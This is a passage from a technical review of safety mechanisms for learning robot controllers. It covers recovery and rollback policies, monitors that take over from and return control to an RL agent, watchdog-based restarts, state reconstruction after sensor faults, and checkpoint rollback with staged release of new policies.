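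On a block-stacking task, EWAM succeeded in 94.4% of runs, compared with 87.2% for the frozen policy alone, and Zhou and Miao partly credit rollback for this. Their rollback uses a simulator checkpoint, which a real robot would have to replace with a movement. They didn't test block stacking without rollback, so it is unclear how much of the gain a real robot could keep. They removed rollback only on an easier task, putting a banana in a bowl, where the system had rolled back 1.2 times per run on average. Removing it lengthened the run from 9.27 to 10.27 seconds but caused no failures. They acknowledge that they have no real-robot experiments and have not validated the replacement movement on hardware.

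A more realistic design moves the arm. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, place a small decision-making policy above a frozen one that controls the arm. Every five steps it either lets the arm continue or chooses one of three recoveries:

- RETRY drives the arm back to the best of its last 15 states.
- REPAIR drives it back to the best of its last 30 states in which it was touching nothing.
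- RESET gives up and starts the task again.

The best state is the one with the highest combined quality score. One part of the score falls when the robot moves jerkily, or hardly moves despite commands for large movements. The other part falls when its movements differ from those at the same stage of 50 earlier successful runs.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four sets of simulated tasks with four different arm policies, and counted every RESET as a failure. In one test they replaced the arm's commands with random noise for five steps in each run. On the set with the longest tasks, the method raised the average success rate by 39.2 percentage points. One policy, OpenVLA, went from 33.4% to 67.6%.

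A retreat is best suited to such a brief disturbance, because the policy did not cause the failure and can try again. A policy that gets a grasp wrong may get it wrong again from the same pose. Even so, OpenVLA's success rate on the long tasks also rose without the noise, from 54.0% to 74.5%, so a second attempt often helps with a policy's own mistakes. Policies that already succeeded almost every time gained little, and in a few cases did slightly worse.

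The gripper stays open during RETRY and REPAIR. That makes sense after a missed grasp, but if the arm is holding a glass in the air, it will drop it. The choice of recovery should therefore depend on what the robot is holding. When objects fell outside the arm's reach, the decision-making policy tended to choose RESET. In a simulator, RESET puts the objects back automatically, but in a kitchen a person has to do it.

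Real arms have retreated successfully on a narrower range of tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Franka arm and a UR5 arm on tasks such as inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon. Their system, AutoSERL, starts from one human demonstration, on which an engineer marks a safe position and a position in stable contact with the target. The arm is probably stuck if the point on the demonstrated path closest to it moves less than 5 millimetres in 20 steps and lies between the two marks. A motion planner then moves the arm to the safe position, and the arm replays the demonstration up to the contact position.

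After training, with all interventions switched off, the policies succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts on each of six tasks. SERL, an existing method, succeeded in 0 to 20 with 20 demonstrations and the same training time. These figures don't measure how reliably the arms retreated. Better evidence that the retreat helps comes from two insertion tasks, where Liu and colleagues removed it but kept another mechanism that guided the arm along the demonstrated path. Training then went worse than with SERL, because the guidance could lead the arm into a jam that it had no quick way to leave.

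The tasks suit a retreat well because the arm always carries one object towards one fixed target, and a jammed plug is usually undamaged. Liu and colleagues accept that a single demonstrated path is not enough for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

### Learned reset and recovery policies

For such tasks, researchers train a policy to return the machine to a safe state. In *Leave No Trace* (2018), Eysenbach and colleagues trained a reset policy alongside the task policy to bring the robot back to a safe starting state after each attempt, so that a person didn't have to. The reset policy also took over before the robot carried out an action if its value estimate suggested that it couldn't get the robot back afterward.

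*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) separated the task from the avoidance of danger. One policy pursues the task, and a recovery policy takes over when a third network, the safety critic, predicts trouble. For an action a in state s, the critic estimates

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × the expected Q of the next state and action,

where c is 1 if the robot violates a limit now and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in five steps gives Q = 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and one in ten steps gives 0.35. The threshold for a takeover therefore sets how far ahead the critic responds, as well as how much risk it accepts.

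In a simulator, a robot can practise without either kind of help, because crashing does no damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, let simulated wheeled robots continue after a first collision and reset the scene only after a second. In an environment the robots had not trained in, the final success rate rose from 74% to 80%, apparently because they got more practice in difficult spots. A real robot might be too badly damaged by its first collision to keep practising.

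Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, applied the approach of *Recovery RL* to robot arms that already know a task and continue to train on it. They point out that "recovery" is a misleading name for many such methods, which prevent failures but do nothing after one happens. They focus on failures that a robot cannot fix by itself, such as spilling water, breaking glass or knocking an object out of reach.

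Their system, FARL, replaces the safety critic with a world model. Before each action, the model predicts the next few steps under the current task policy and adds up the predicted violations, giving less weight to later ones. If the total exceeds a limit, the recovery policy acts instead. Li and colleagues trained the world model partly on recorded failures and the recovery policy on demonstrations of escapes from near-failures. Both stay fixed while the task policy learns. Because the model simulates the current task policy, its predictions can account for updates to that policy, but they can't account for changes in the table, the gripper or the objects.

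In simulation on four tasks, with a million training steps for each, FARL reduced the number of runs with a failure by an average of 43.6% compared with Uni-O4, the same training method without any protection. Two other tests replaced FARL's world model with the critic from *Recovery RL* and, separately, its recovery policy with a planner that samples many possible movements and picks the best safe one. The table shows the average number of runs with a failure.

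| Simulated task | FARL | With the *Recovery RL* critic | With a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck without losing it over the edge | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Knock a ball into a goal without losing it | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

FARL had the fewest failures on every task, although results on the last task varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance. Its advantage was largest with the rolling ball, where the robot has to look ahead. But even FARL failed hundreds or thousands of times per task, which would be unsafe if the vases were real.

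Li and colleagues report 73.1% fewer failures than with Uni-O4 on a real Franka arm, across three tasks with 50 training runs each. They count time steps spent in a failure state, so a long failure counts more than a short one. They treated the pushed object as fragile, though it was not glass. The reduction is still large, and it required 30 to 60 minutes of human demonstrations per task.

They also report that performance improved by 11.3%, which matches FARL's average gain over its own scores before training. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 gained about 15%, though from lower starting scores. FARL finished ahead on two of the three tasks and slightly behind on the third. These results suggest that the protection didn't hinder learning much, but they don't establish that it made the robot learn better.

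Walking robots need a different kind of recovery because they can fall at any moment. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) trained a recovery policy in simulation to bring a four-legged Unitree Go2 back to a stable stand from many positions. The policy takes over when the body is about to tilt beyond a set limit. It does not depend on the task, so the same policy can protect a robot learning to trot and one learning to jump.

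SLowRL also restricts what the robot can learn. Training freezes the original weights W₀ of each layer and changes only an added term BA, where B is a single column of numbers and A a single row. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, training adjusts 512 numbers instead of 65,536. The table shows the average number of failures, such as falls and collisions, during training.

| Method | Trot | Jump |
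|---|---|---|
| Training all weights, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Training all weights, with the recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2.0 |

The recovery policy alone prevented about half of the failures in the trot and three quarters in the jump. Most of the remaining failures disappeared when training could change the policy only slightly, so a developer who wants fewer falls should consider the size of the updates as well as the fallback. These figures are averages over only four training runs, and Daneshmand and colleagues report the jump results inconsistently. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 27 failures instead of 17.5 for the middle row and claim none for SLowRL.

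SLowRL's headline 46.5% reduction in training time is the average of 38% for the trot and 55% for the jump, both measured when moving a policy from one simulator to another. In 60 minutes of training the jump on the real Go2, SLowRL raised the average reward from −19 to −7. Training all weights with the recovery policy in place raised it only to about −15.

A person still has to define the safe region. Daneshmand and colleagues found that learning it in simulation often failed because the learned boundary did not match the real robot's physics. FARL avoids part of this problem on the Franka arm by learning from failures that an operator produced on the real machine. That is feasible for an arm pushing a ball across a table, but few people would deliberately crash a walking robot dozens of times to collect such data.

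### When to hand control back

Once the plant is safe, the monitor needs a rule for returning control to the agent. If it returns control at the same boundary that triggered the takeover, control can switch back and forth repeatedly. Suppose a monitor takes over a heated vessel at 80°C and returns control as soon as the temperature is below 80°C. A faulty agent warms the vessel by 0.1 degrees per second, the fallback controller cools it equally fast, and the monitor checks once a second. Control then switches between them about every second for as long as the fault lasts. This wears out the valves and keeps the vessel at the edge of its recoverable region, where even a small additional error could make recovery impossible.

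The simplest remedy is a margin between the two boundaries, which engineers call hysteresis. If control returns to the agent only at 75°C, the vessel takes 50 seconds to cool and another 50 to warm up again, so takeovers occur once every 100 seconds.

Another remedy is a minimum waiting time, which keeps the two controllers from undoing each other's work. Suppose each controller shrinks its own energy-like function at a rate λ while it is in charge, and that changing from one function to the other can multiply the value by up to μ. If T is the time between switches, each wait and switch multiplies the value by at most μe^(−λT). It therefore falls over time if

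T > ln(μ)/λ.

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, each controller must stay in charge for at least 2.8 seconds. The argument holds only if both controllers stabilise the plant, but a Simplex design assumes nothing about the agent. The wait must also be limited to handbacks, because a monitor that waits before taking over may act too late. With an untrusted agent, a waiting time therefore reduces switching but does not guarantee that the plant settles.

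Before returning control, the monitor can also test the agent by simulating the plant under the agent's control and checking that the plant stays clear of the takeover boundary. The faulty agent takes 50 seconds to reach 80°C from 75°C, so the monitor would return control after a ten-second simulation but not after a sixty-second one. The simulation must use the same weights that will take control, and if the agent explores at random, the monitor must run it more than once.

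Handing control back to the agent can cause a jolt. An agent that remembers recent observations may act on the plant's state from before the takeover, or command full speed from a rover that is standing still. Running the agent in shadow mode for a few seconds updates its memory, and limiting how quickly commands can change smooths the first movements.

Even if the handback requires a margin or a waiting time, an agent can regain control, fail again a minute later and repeat this all day. The vessel stays safe, but the batch is never finished. Designers can limit the number of handbacks and have the system call a person after, say, the third takeover in an hour.

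### Making recovery repay lost progress

Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, designed their rule for a 6,000 kg mobile robot. It uses a function V that is zero at the goal and measures how far the robot is from completing its task, taking into account its distance, direction and speed. The rule works as follows:

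1. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor checks whether the learned policy's last action lowered V by enough.
2. If it did not, a recovery controller takes over and the monitor records the current value of V as B. The rejected action may already have raised V by some amount, up to a limit Δ. This increase is the debt.
3. The recovery controller drives towards the goal. It hands control back only when V is at most B − δ, where the repayment δ is larger than Δ. A minimum waiting time must also have passed, and the robot must be in a state from which the learned policy may drive.

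After a handback, V is at most B − δ. Every action that the monitor accepts lowers it further, and the action that triggers the next takeover raises it by at most Δ. The value recorded at the next takeover therefore satisfies

B_next ≤ B − (δ − Δ).

Suppose V never exceeds 100, Δ is 3 and δ is 5. Each cycle lowers the recorded value by at least 2, so there can be at most 51 takeovers before the robot reaches its goal. With δ = 2, each cycle could leave the robot further away than the last, and the switching might never end. A waiting time alone would not prevent this, because the time can pass without any progress if the wheels slip on soft ground.

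The rule does more to preserve progress than to protect people, because the monitor checks an action after the robot has carried it out, whereas a Simplex monitor checks it beforehand. The part of the proof about the learned policy also covers the robot's state only at the 50-millisecond checks.

In simulation, the robot reached its goal in 20 of 20 runs with the repayment rule and in 18 of 20 without it. The other two runs ended because the supervisor found no permitted way to continue, not because the robot crashed. A difference of two runs could easily be chance. The learned policy and the recovery controller each reached the goal in all 20 runs on their own, so these tests were too easy to show that the robot needed a supervisor.

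The rule reduced switching. There were 320 handbacks with it and 796 without it, 742 of which would have broken the rule. In a third version, which never handed control back, the supervisor's stopping condition ended all 20 runs early. Heydari Shahna and colleagues rightly do not treat this as evidence for handback.

They then ran 24 trials with the real robot on asphalt and soft ground. The recovery controller took over eight times, and each time it cleared the debt and returned control. This is a useful demonstration on a machine heavy enough to kill someone, but eight successes in eight attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 63%.

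The trials also did not verify the theorem's conditions. The proof assumes that the robot's state is known exactly, that disturbances stay within known limits, and that a computed certificate establishes the value of Δ and the states from which recovery works. Heydari Shahna and colleagues describe how to construct such a certificate but did not establish one for the simulated or the real robot.

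The learned policy was frozen throughout, so the guarantee may not hold for an agent that keeps learning. Δ bounds how far one action of this particular policy can set back the robot's progress. If an update raised Δ from 3 to 6 while the progress the robot must regain before handback stayed at 5, the guarantee would be lost, but the monitor would go on handing back control as before. An agent that learns during operation would need a new value of Δ after each update, or a required gain large enough to cover every policy it might learn.

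## Restarting the control computer while the machine keeps moving

The rules for takeover and handback run on a computer, which can freeze. If the fallback controller runs on the same computer as the agent, nothing steers the rover after a freeze until the computer has restarted.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer restarts the computer when software stops resetting it. The timer needs no model of the plant or the agent, so it is simple enough to trust.

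A reset of the watchdog timer shows only that the code sending it is still running. If a background program resets the timer ten times a second, the control program can hang for hours without a restart. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) therefore ties the reset to the control tasks. Each critical task records when it finished, using an external clock and a small memory that keeps its contents through a restart. A checking program resets the watchdog only if the task that was due has finished. If the checking program itself hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a restart.

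A watchdog detects late or missing output but not wrong output, so the commands also need a check. A policy that commands full speed towards a crate will not trigger the watchdog if its commands arrive on schedule.

### One control cycle

The design of Jagtap and colleagues combines the two on a single processor. In their terms the agent is the mission controller, the monitor is the decision module and the fallback controller is the base controller. Each control cycle has four steps:

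1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks it, then writes its decision, the agent's command and the number of the cycle to a fixed place in memory.
3. Just before the cycle ends, the computer reads the sensors and the fallback controller computes a safe command from the new readings.
4. A short final program compares the stored cycle number with the current one. If they match, it sends the actuators whichever command the monitor chose and resets the watchdog.

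If the numbers differ, the monitor or the fallback controller has missed its deadline. The final program then does not reset the watchdog timer, so the timer runs out at the end of the cycle and the computer reloads all its software from read-only storage.

The monitor must finish checking a new command before it takes effect, so it predicts the state at that moment from the previous reading and the command already in force. A computer that has just restarted has no record of the command in force, so the fallback controller always controls the first cycle after a restart.

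### How long one command must last

Let τ_c be the length of a cycle and τ_r the restart time. Any command may have to last for τ_c + τ_r, because a fault can strike in the next cycle and the watchdog fires only when that cycle ends. Let x(t) be the plant's state t seconds after the command reaches the actuators, and let S be the safe set. The design needs a set of states I from which the fallback controller can always find a command that meets three conditions:

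- x(τ_c) is in I, so the next cycle can go ahead normally if there is no fault.
- x(τ_c + τ_r) is in I, so the fallback controller can keep the plant safe after a restart.
- x(t) is in S at every moment from 0 to τ_c + τ_r.

The monitor applies the same conditions to the agent's command and substitutes the fallback's if any of them fails.

Suppose the level in a tank is 0.3 metres below the rim and rising at 0.02 metres per second. If the inlet valve stays as it is, the tank overflows after 15 seconds. A 10-second restart is therefore safe, but during a 20-second restart the tank would overflow 5 seconds before the computer is working again.

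The tank can still overflow after the restart, because the level keeps rising while the valve closes. With a control cycle of one second, the level is 0.08 metres below the rim when the 10-second restart ends. If the valve then takes 10 seconds to close, with the flow falling steadily, the level rises another 0.1 metres and the tank overflows. If the valve closes in 5 seconds, the level rises only 0.05 metres and stays below the rim.

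An engineer who cannot shorten the 20-second restart can still protect the tank by limiting the agent's commands. With the faster valve and 0.3 metres of margin, the monitor would have to keep the level from rising faster than about 0.0127 metres per second. A slow restart therefore reduces performance even if the computer never crashes. The set I shrinks as τ_r grows, and for some plants it is empty. The remaining options are a faster computer, looser safety limits or a fallback controller on its own hardware.

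### The pendulum and the helicopter

Jagtap and colleagues tested the design on a commercial chip that originally took seconds to boot. They put the control programs inside the bootloader, the software that runs first after a reset, and got the restart time below 250 milliseconds. Adding the 50-millisecond cycle to the restart time meant that every command had to be safe for 300 milliseconds.

The real chip controlled a PC simulation of the inverted pendulum, which it had to keep within 45 degrees of upright. The helicopter was a physical laboratory model with two rotors, which had to stay clear of the surface below. A laptop took four hours to compute the helicopter's set I. The calculation covers only certain moments, so to keep the helicopter safe between them, the limits at those moments also had to be tighter. The permitted pitch rate fell from 1.5 to 0.0825 radians per second, about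 an eighteenth of the original, so the agent has much less freedom than the physical limits suggest.

The plants stayed safe under all seven kinds of fault injected in the tests. Three of these, such as sending no output or commanding maximum voltage in the wrong direction, affected only the agent's program, and the fallback controller handled them without a restart. The other four were a task that ran too long, a task that kept the serial port locked, a frozen operating system and a reboot. These led to restarts, after which the system carried on.

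This is good evidence that the mechanism works on real hardware, but the paper does not report how often each fault was injected. None of the faults corrupted the output of the monitor or the fallback controller, so the tests stayed within the design's assumptions.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires reliable hardware, since reloading software cannot repair a burnt-out processor. It also requires actuators that hold their last value. The output pins of a rebooting board can emit stray signals, so Jagtap and colleagues suggest a separate chip that keeps generating the motor signal. Some motor drives switch off when commands stop arriving, and an engineer using one would have to redo the calculation with the motor off.

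The design tolerates faults that stop the monitor, the fallback controller or the final program from producing output, but not faults that change their output. For example, if a fault changed the monitor's stored decision from "reject" to "accept", the cycle number would still match, so the watchdog would not fire.

The last assumption is that no new system fault occurs for a time τ_r after booting, so that the fallback controller can act at least once. If the tank's computer crashes again before it can close the valve, the level rises by another 0.2 metres, but only 0.08 metres are left. I think this is the weakest assumption for a learning agent. Random glitches rarely happen twice in ten seconds, but a program that crashed because of its stored data will probably crash again when it reloads that data.

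A sensible precaution is to start the fallback controller first and leave the agent off after a second crash. Jagtap and colleagues were working on a staged start, in which one processor core boots only what the fallback controller needs while the others load the full operating system. A staged start would also suit agents with large neural networks. The restart time in the condition ends when the fallback controller sends its first command, so the network can take a minute to load without endangering the plant.

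### Restarting on a schedule

Corrupted software can keep resetting a watchdog timer so that it never restarts the computer. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that restarts the computer repeatedly, whether or not anything seems wrong. After each boot, the computer stays cut off from the network while the fallback controller steadies the plant. Meanwhile, a program calculates how long the plant could receive the worst possible commands and still be recoverable after another restart. It sends this time to a separate timer chip that accepts only one setting per boot. The network and the main controller then start, and run until the chip forces the next restart.

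| | Laboratory helicopter | Simulated warehouse heating and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time until the next restart | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Reboot time | 0.39 s (measured) | 10 s (assumed) |
| Share of time the main controller runs | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The shares in the last row are averages based on the researchers' estimate of how often the plant is in each part of its range. In the harshest test, a malicious program switched off the helicopter's fans as soon as it gained control. The helicopter never hit the surface, but it made no progress either. The method therefore suits the warehouse far better than the helicopter.

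Restarting in flight is even harder for ordinary drones. *FIRED* (2017) measured a reboot time of about 1.5 seconds for a common quadcopter flight controller. A drone flying at 5 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in that time. Some safety equipment cannot restart in flight at all. *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015) describes a drone's parachute unit whose start-up check needs a person to open and close a sensor by hand.

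### Rebuilding the state estimate

Once it has booted, the computer needs to know the plant's current state. Jagtap and colleagues simply read the sensors, but a satellite receiver may still be searching for its position, or a sensor may be giving false readings. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery*, fill such gaps from stored data. Their checkpoints contain estimates of the plant's state and the commands sent to it. They leave the plant where it is and roll the estimate forward to the present:

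x̂_k = A^N x̄_{k−N} + Σ A^{i−1} B u_{k−i}, summed over i from 1 to N.

Here x̄_{k−N} is the trusted estimate from N cycles ago, A describes how the state changes by itself in one cycle, and B gives the effect of a command u. Suppose the tank's level was 1.50 metres 20 seconds ago, and the log records that the inlet then raised it by 0.02 metres per second for 12 seconds and closed. The level should now be 1.74 metres. The prediction replaces only the values from failed sensors.

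Kong and colleagues designed this method for sensor attacks and faults. When the computer also needs recovery, they restore its software before the state estimate. The log has a gap during the restart, but the actuators held one command throughout, so the calculation still works if that command and the time survived the reboot.

If a detector takes up to 5 seconds to detect a false sensor, the states recorded in the 5 seconds before an alarm may already be wrong and unsafe to use as checkpoints. Kong and colleagues therefore hold new states in a buffer and trust them only after the detector's window has passed without an alarm.

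The estimate also gets worse with time. If leaks and uneven inflow can change the tank's level by up to 0.002 metres per second, the error after 20 seconds could reach 0.04 metres, and the monitor should assume a level of 1.78 metres. Kong and colleagues stop relying on predictions when the largest possible error exceeds what the plant can tolerate.

One experiment tested the method on a small vehicle with a false speed reading from its left wheel. Without recovery, the controller stopped that wheel and the vehicle kept turning. With recovery, this lasted for one second, until the prediction took over and the wheels ran at almost the same speed. Their speeds then slowly diverged. The comparison shows one run of each kind, so it provides little evidence about reliability. The recovery also did not correct the turn the vehicle had already made.

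Most robots have several control loops that run at different rates, for example one for position and another for speed. Combining a position from one moment with a speed from another can describe a state that never occurred. Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* by saving data from all the loops at the same instant. They also extend the method to nonlinear plants. On a simulated ground robot, their estimates were more accurate than those of a standard estimator, an extended Kalman filter, running without checkpoints. This comparison is weak evidence for the method, because such a filter is not designed to handle corrupted readings.

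*SpecGuard* (2024) makes a harder comparison, testing state reconstruction on robotic vehicles under attack against two alternatives: combining several sensors, and cleaning their signals with a neural network. Reconstruction had a third of the mean squared error of either alternative. Because the errors are squared, its typical error was about 40% smaller.

### What a learning agent loses

A restart from read-only storage restores the policy the agent was installed with, unless a program saved newer weights elsewhere. If the rover's agent updates its weights once a second and saves them every ten minutes, a restart loses up to 600 updates. It may also lose the recent experience the agent was training on and the running averages that many learning algorithms use to set the size of the next update.

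Spacecraft engineers face a simpler version of this problem. *Daedalus 2* (2024) describes a small craft, ejected from a rocket, whose computer regularly saves the stage of flight, the time and the last page of memory it wrote. After a reboot, the computer skips a few pages ahead in case it wrote to them after the last save. This is enough for a data recorder, but a learning agent can recover lost updates only by training again, preferably on saved experience.

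Saving the agent's weights more often means a restart loses less learning, but it also makes the saved copy more likely to include the update that caused the trouble. A restart removes a bad update that existed only in memory. The physical guarantee holds in both cases because the monitor checks every command, whichever weights produced it, but the agent does no useful work if the monitor keeps rejecting its commands.

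Writing a large network to storage on a shared processor could delay the fallback controller and so trigger a restart. A crash halfway through the write could leave a file that mixes old and new weights, so the program should write each new copy beside the old one and switch to it only when it is complete.

Scheduled restarts can erase what an agent has learned. *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023) describes a drone that saves a clean copy of its software before the main controller takes charge, and restores that copy at every refresh. The copy is trustworthy because it was saved before anything could have corrupted the software, but for the same reason it contains nothing learned since then. On the laboratory helicopter, an agent would have at most 1.23 seconds to learn before a restart wiped its memory. Saving the weights just before each restart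 would preserve what the agent had learned, but also any damage from an attack or a fault, so the computer should reload them only after a separate test.

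## Rolling back what the agent has learned

A restarted computer still has to load some version of the policy. If the agent has learned something harmful since its last test, engineers need an older version that still works. They also need a way to keep bad versions out of service and a rule for withdrawing any that get through. These measures restore the software but not the physical state of the plant.

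### What a usable checkpoint contains

Some frozen policies can run from their weights alone, but a learning agent needs several other things as well. If one of these comes from a different version than the restored weights, the weights can be useless or dangerous.

| Saved with the weights | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Optimiser state | The first updates after the restore have the wrong size or direction |
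| Exploration settings | The agent explores too much or too little |
| Replay data, the stored experience it trains on | The old weights train on data from the faulty period |
| Input normalisation | The policy receives every measurement on the wrong scale |
| Detector thresholds | Alarms calibrated for another version come too often or too rarely |
| Notes and performance records | The system chooses skills by the record of a version no longer in use |
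| Software version and number format | The checkpoint does not load, or it learns differently |
| Hardware condition | The policy meets brakes or sensors unlike those it was tested with |

Input normalisation is easy to overlook in a rollback. Before a measurement reaches the policy, software usually subtracts the average of past readings and divides by their spread. Suppose the average distance was 3 metres when Sunday's policy was trained and has since fallen to 2, with a spread of 1 metre both times. If the rollback restores the policy but keeps the new average, a crate 1 metre away becomes (1 − 2)/1 = −1. Sunday's policy learned to treat −1 as 2 metres, so it brakes too late.

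The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns errors into changes to the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps a running average of recent gradients (the directions in which the weights should move). If an engineer restores the weights but keeps the average from the bad training run, the next updates continue in the bad direction. With the usual setting, the leftover average shrinks by a tenth at each step, so on its own it moves the weights about as far as nine more bad steps (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9). In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) published the weights of their trained robot policies, but they warn that training cannot resume from these files because it also needs the state of the optimiser and of the program that controls exploration.

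In the same study, the number format also affected how much damage training did. The weights were stored in a 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes, and 96% of the weights in the action-producing part of the network stayed identical over three consecutive iterations. The same learning rate did much more damage with a 32-bit copy that keeps small changes. One run lost four of its seven tasks in the 16-bit format, and a run with the same random seed lost all seven with the 32-bit copy. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that a correct set of weights can fail after a restore because the new training program rounds differently.

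A checkpoint can also run well but be a poor starting point for further training. Many agents explore by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to their actions, and σ can shrink too far during training. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) shows that in PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, the gradients grow roughly as 1/σ and the curvature of the training objective as 1/σ², under certain assumptions. If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the curvature grows about 25-fold, and a learning rate that used to be stable can change the weights too much. A policy with almost no noise could therefore pass every driving test and collapse after a few more updates. An earlier checkpoint with a larger σ may be a safer place to resume learning. The paper also cites work in which partly resetting Adam's averages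 helped networks keep learning, so restoring the optimiser's exact state is not always best.

The robot-skill system in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) had two gaps of this kind. Its original list of required software specified simulator versions that could not run the code. After a rollback, the system also kept each skill's record of the best reward so far, even if the version just removed had earned it.

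The notes an agent writes for itself need checkpoints too. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied robots in which a language model plans the task, calls a learned policy or scripted movements, and writes itself notes with advice after each attempt. They compared their system, Robo-COP, with one whose policy weights were frozen. On a simulated block-sorting task, the frozen system succeeded in 61% of 100 practice attempts but in only 6% of the tests that followed, which used the notes saved at the end of practice. Because the weights hadn't changed, the notes are the most likely cause of the drop.

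Robo-COP revises its notes whenever it adopts or rejects a new policy. If it has an old note against using the policy for a particular grasp, it marks the note as unverified for the current version. It keeps the note because the update may not have fixed that grasp.

### How restored weights relearn the same fault

A loose bracket tilts the rover's scanner for one night, so crates appear half a metre farther away than they are. The agent stores the night's readings and learns from them to brake late. In the morning an engineer tightens the bracket and restores the previous day's weights. But 20,000 of the 100,000 records in the replay data still come from that night, so about a fifth of each training batch teaches the agent to brake late again.

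The engineer also has to restore the replay data or remove the night's records. Removing them is possible only if each record includes its time, the policy version and the condition of the sensors. Accurate records of real failures should stay. If the engineer deletes the record of a real collision, the restored agent loses its evidence that the manoeuvre was dangerous and may try it again.

Sometimes the data is sound but the reward is wrong. If the penalty for scraping a wall is too small, the rover will probably learn to scrape walls again, whichever checkpoint it restarts from. Learning should stay off after a rollback until someone has found the cause.

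Robo-COP avoids part of this problem by training every candidate from the original pretrained weights, so no candidate inherits weights from a rejected update. The training data does carry over, and consists of recorded skills that two automated judges have accepted, one based on the execution log and the other on video frames. In simulation, Robo-COP rejected its first candidate on four tasks. The next candidate passed on three of them and failed on the fourth.

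### An old policy on a changed machine

The rover's previous policy starts braking 1.2 metres from a crate at a speed of 2 metres per second. When the brakes could decelerate the rover at 2 metres per second squared, it stopped with 20 centimetres to spare. The brake pads have since worn, and the rover now decelerates at only 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1.33 metres to stop, so under the old policy it would hit the crate at about 0.6 metres per second. The newer policy may have been withdrawn for another fault, but it had learned to brake earlier.

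Nguyen and colleagues note that maintenance also changes the machine. After a mechanic fits new pads, the older policy may be the better match again. Engineers should therefore choose a checkpoint by the hardware condition recorded with it, not just by its date, and test it at low speed before trusting it. If no stored version fits, the fallback controller has to stay in charge while a new policy trains. Moving the robot back to an earlier pose does not help, because the pads are still just as worn.

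### Releasing a new version in stages

Rollback matters less if fewer bad versions reach the plant. A careful release has seven stages:

1. **Candidate.** A copy of the agent trains while the current version, the incumbent, keeps driving with fixed weights.
2. **Held-out tests.** The candidate and the incumbent run the same tests, in situations that neither trained on.
3. **Shadow mode.** The candidate receives live data, and engineers compare its commands with the incumbent's.
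4. **Limited authority.** The candidate drives under tighter limits, such as half a metre per second in one corridor.
5. **Promotion.** The candidate becomes the version in service, and engineers save its complete checkpoint.
6. **Watch period.** A program compares its performance, takeovers and alarms with reference values.
7. **Rollback.** If these get worse than an agreed limit, the fallback controller makes the plant safe and engineers restore an earlier checkpoint.

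An agent that updates its weights every second cannot go through this process for each update. It can train a separate copy and release one version a night, but then a rover that drives onto a slippery floor today won't have a policy trained on that experience until tomorrow. That delay seems acceptable for most machines, provided the monitor can keep the plant safe in the meantime.

Tests before release catch large and frequent failures, such as a candidate that has forgotten how to grasp or takes too long to compute an action, but they often miss rare ones. A fault that appears once in 1,000 approaches has only a 3% chance of appearing in 30 tests, yet a rover that makes 200 approaches a day will encounter it about every five days.

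Shadow mode covers more situations but does not show the consequences of the candidate's commands. If the candidate steers 2 degrees too far left, the incumbent keeps the rover on its path, and the log shows only a small disagreement. If the candidate were in control, a 2-degree heading error would put the rover 35 centimetres off course after 10 metres. Giving the candidate limited authority can reveal this drift safely. Some failures still appear only after longer use, such as when a new driving style slowly overheats a motor, or when people start walking closer to a robot because it now moves more smoothly.

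### Twelve planted faults

Qin and colleagues measured how well a release test and a rollback rule work on a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole. Four learned policies take turns controlling the robot. In each run, the policies went through 13 rounds of training. In three of those rounds, the experimenters replaced the new version with one whose weights they had damaged with random noise. They ran each arrangement four times, which gave twelve damaged versions per arrangement.

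The release test, or gate, ran the candidate and the incumbent for 30 episodes each and admitted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the incumbent's. The gate rejected all twelve damaged versions. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this result was close to guaranteed, because they had chosen the noise to cause losses well above 10%. The measured losses ranged from 16% to 36%.

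The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates. The rate was 0% in two runs and 40% and 50% in the others. It is unknown how many of the rejected candidates were worse, since ordinary training can also make an agent worse. The gate needs 60 test episodes per round, which would take a real robot an hour if each lasted a minute.

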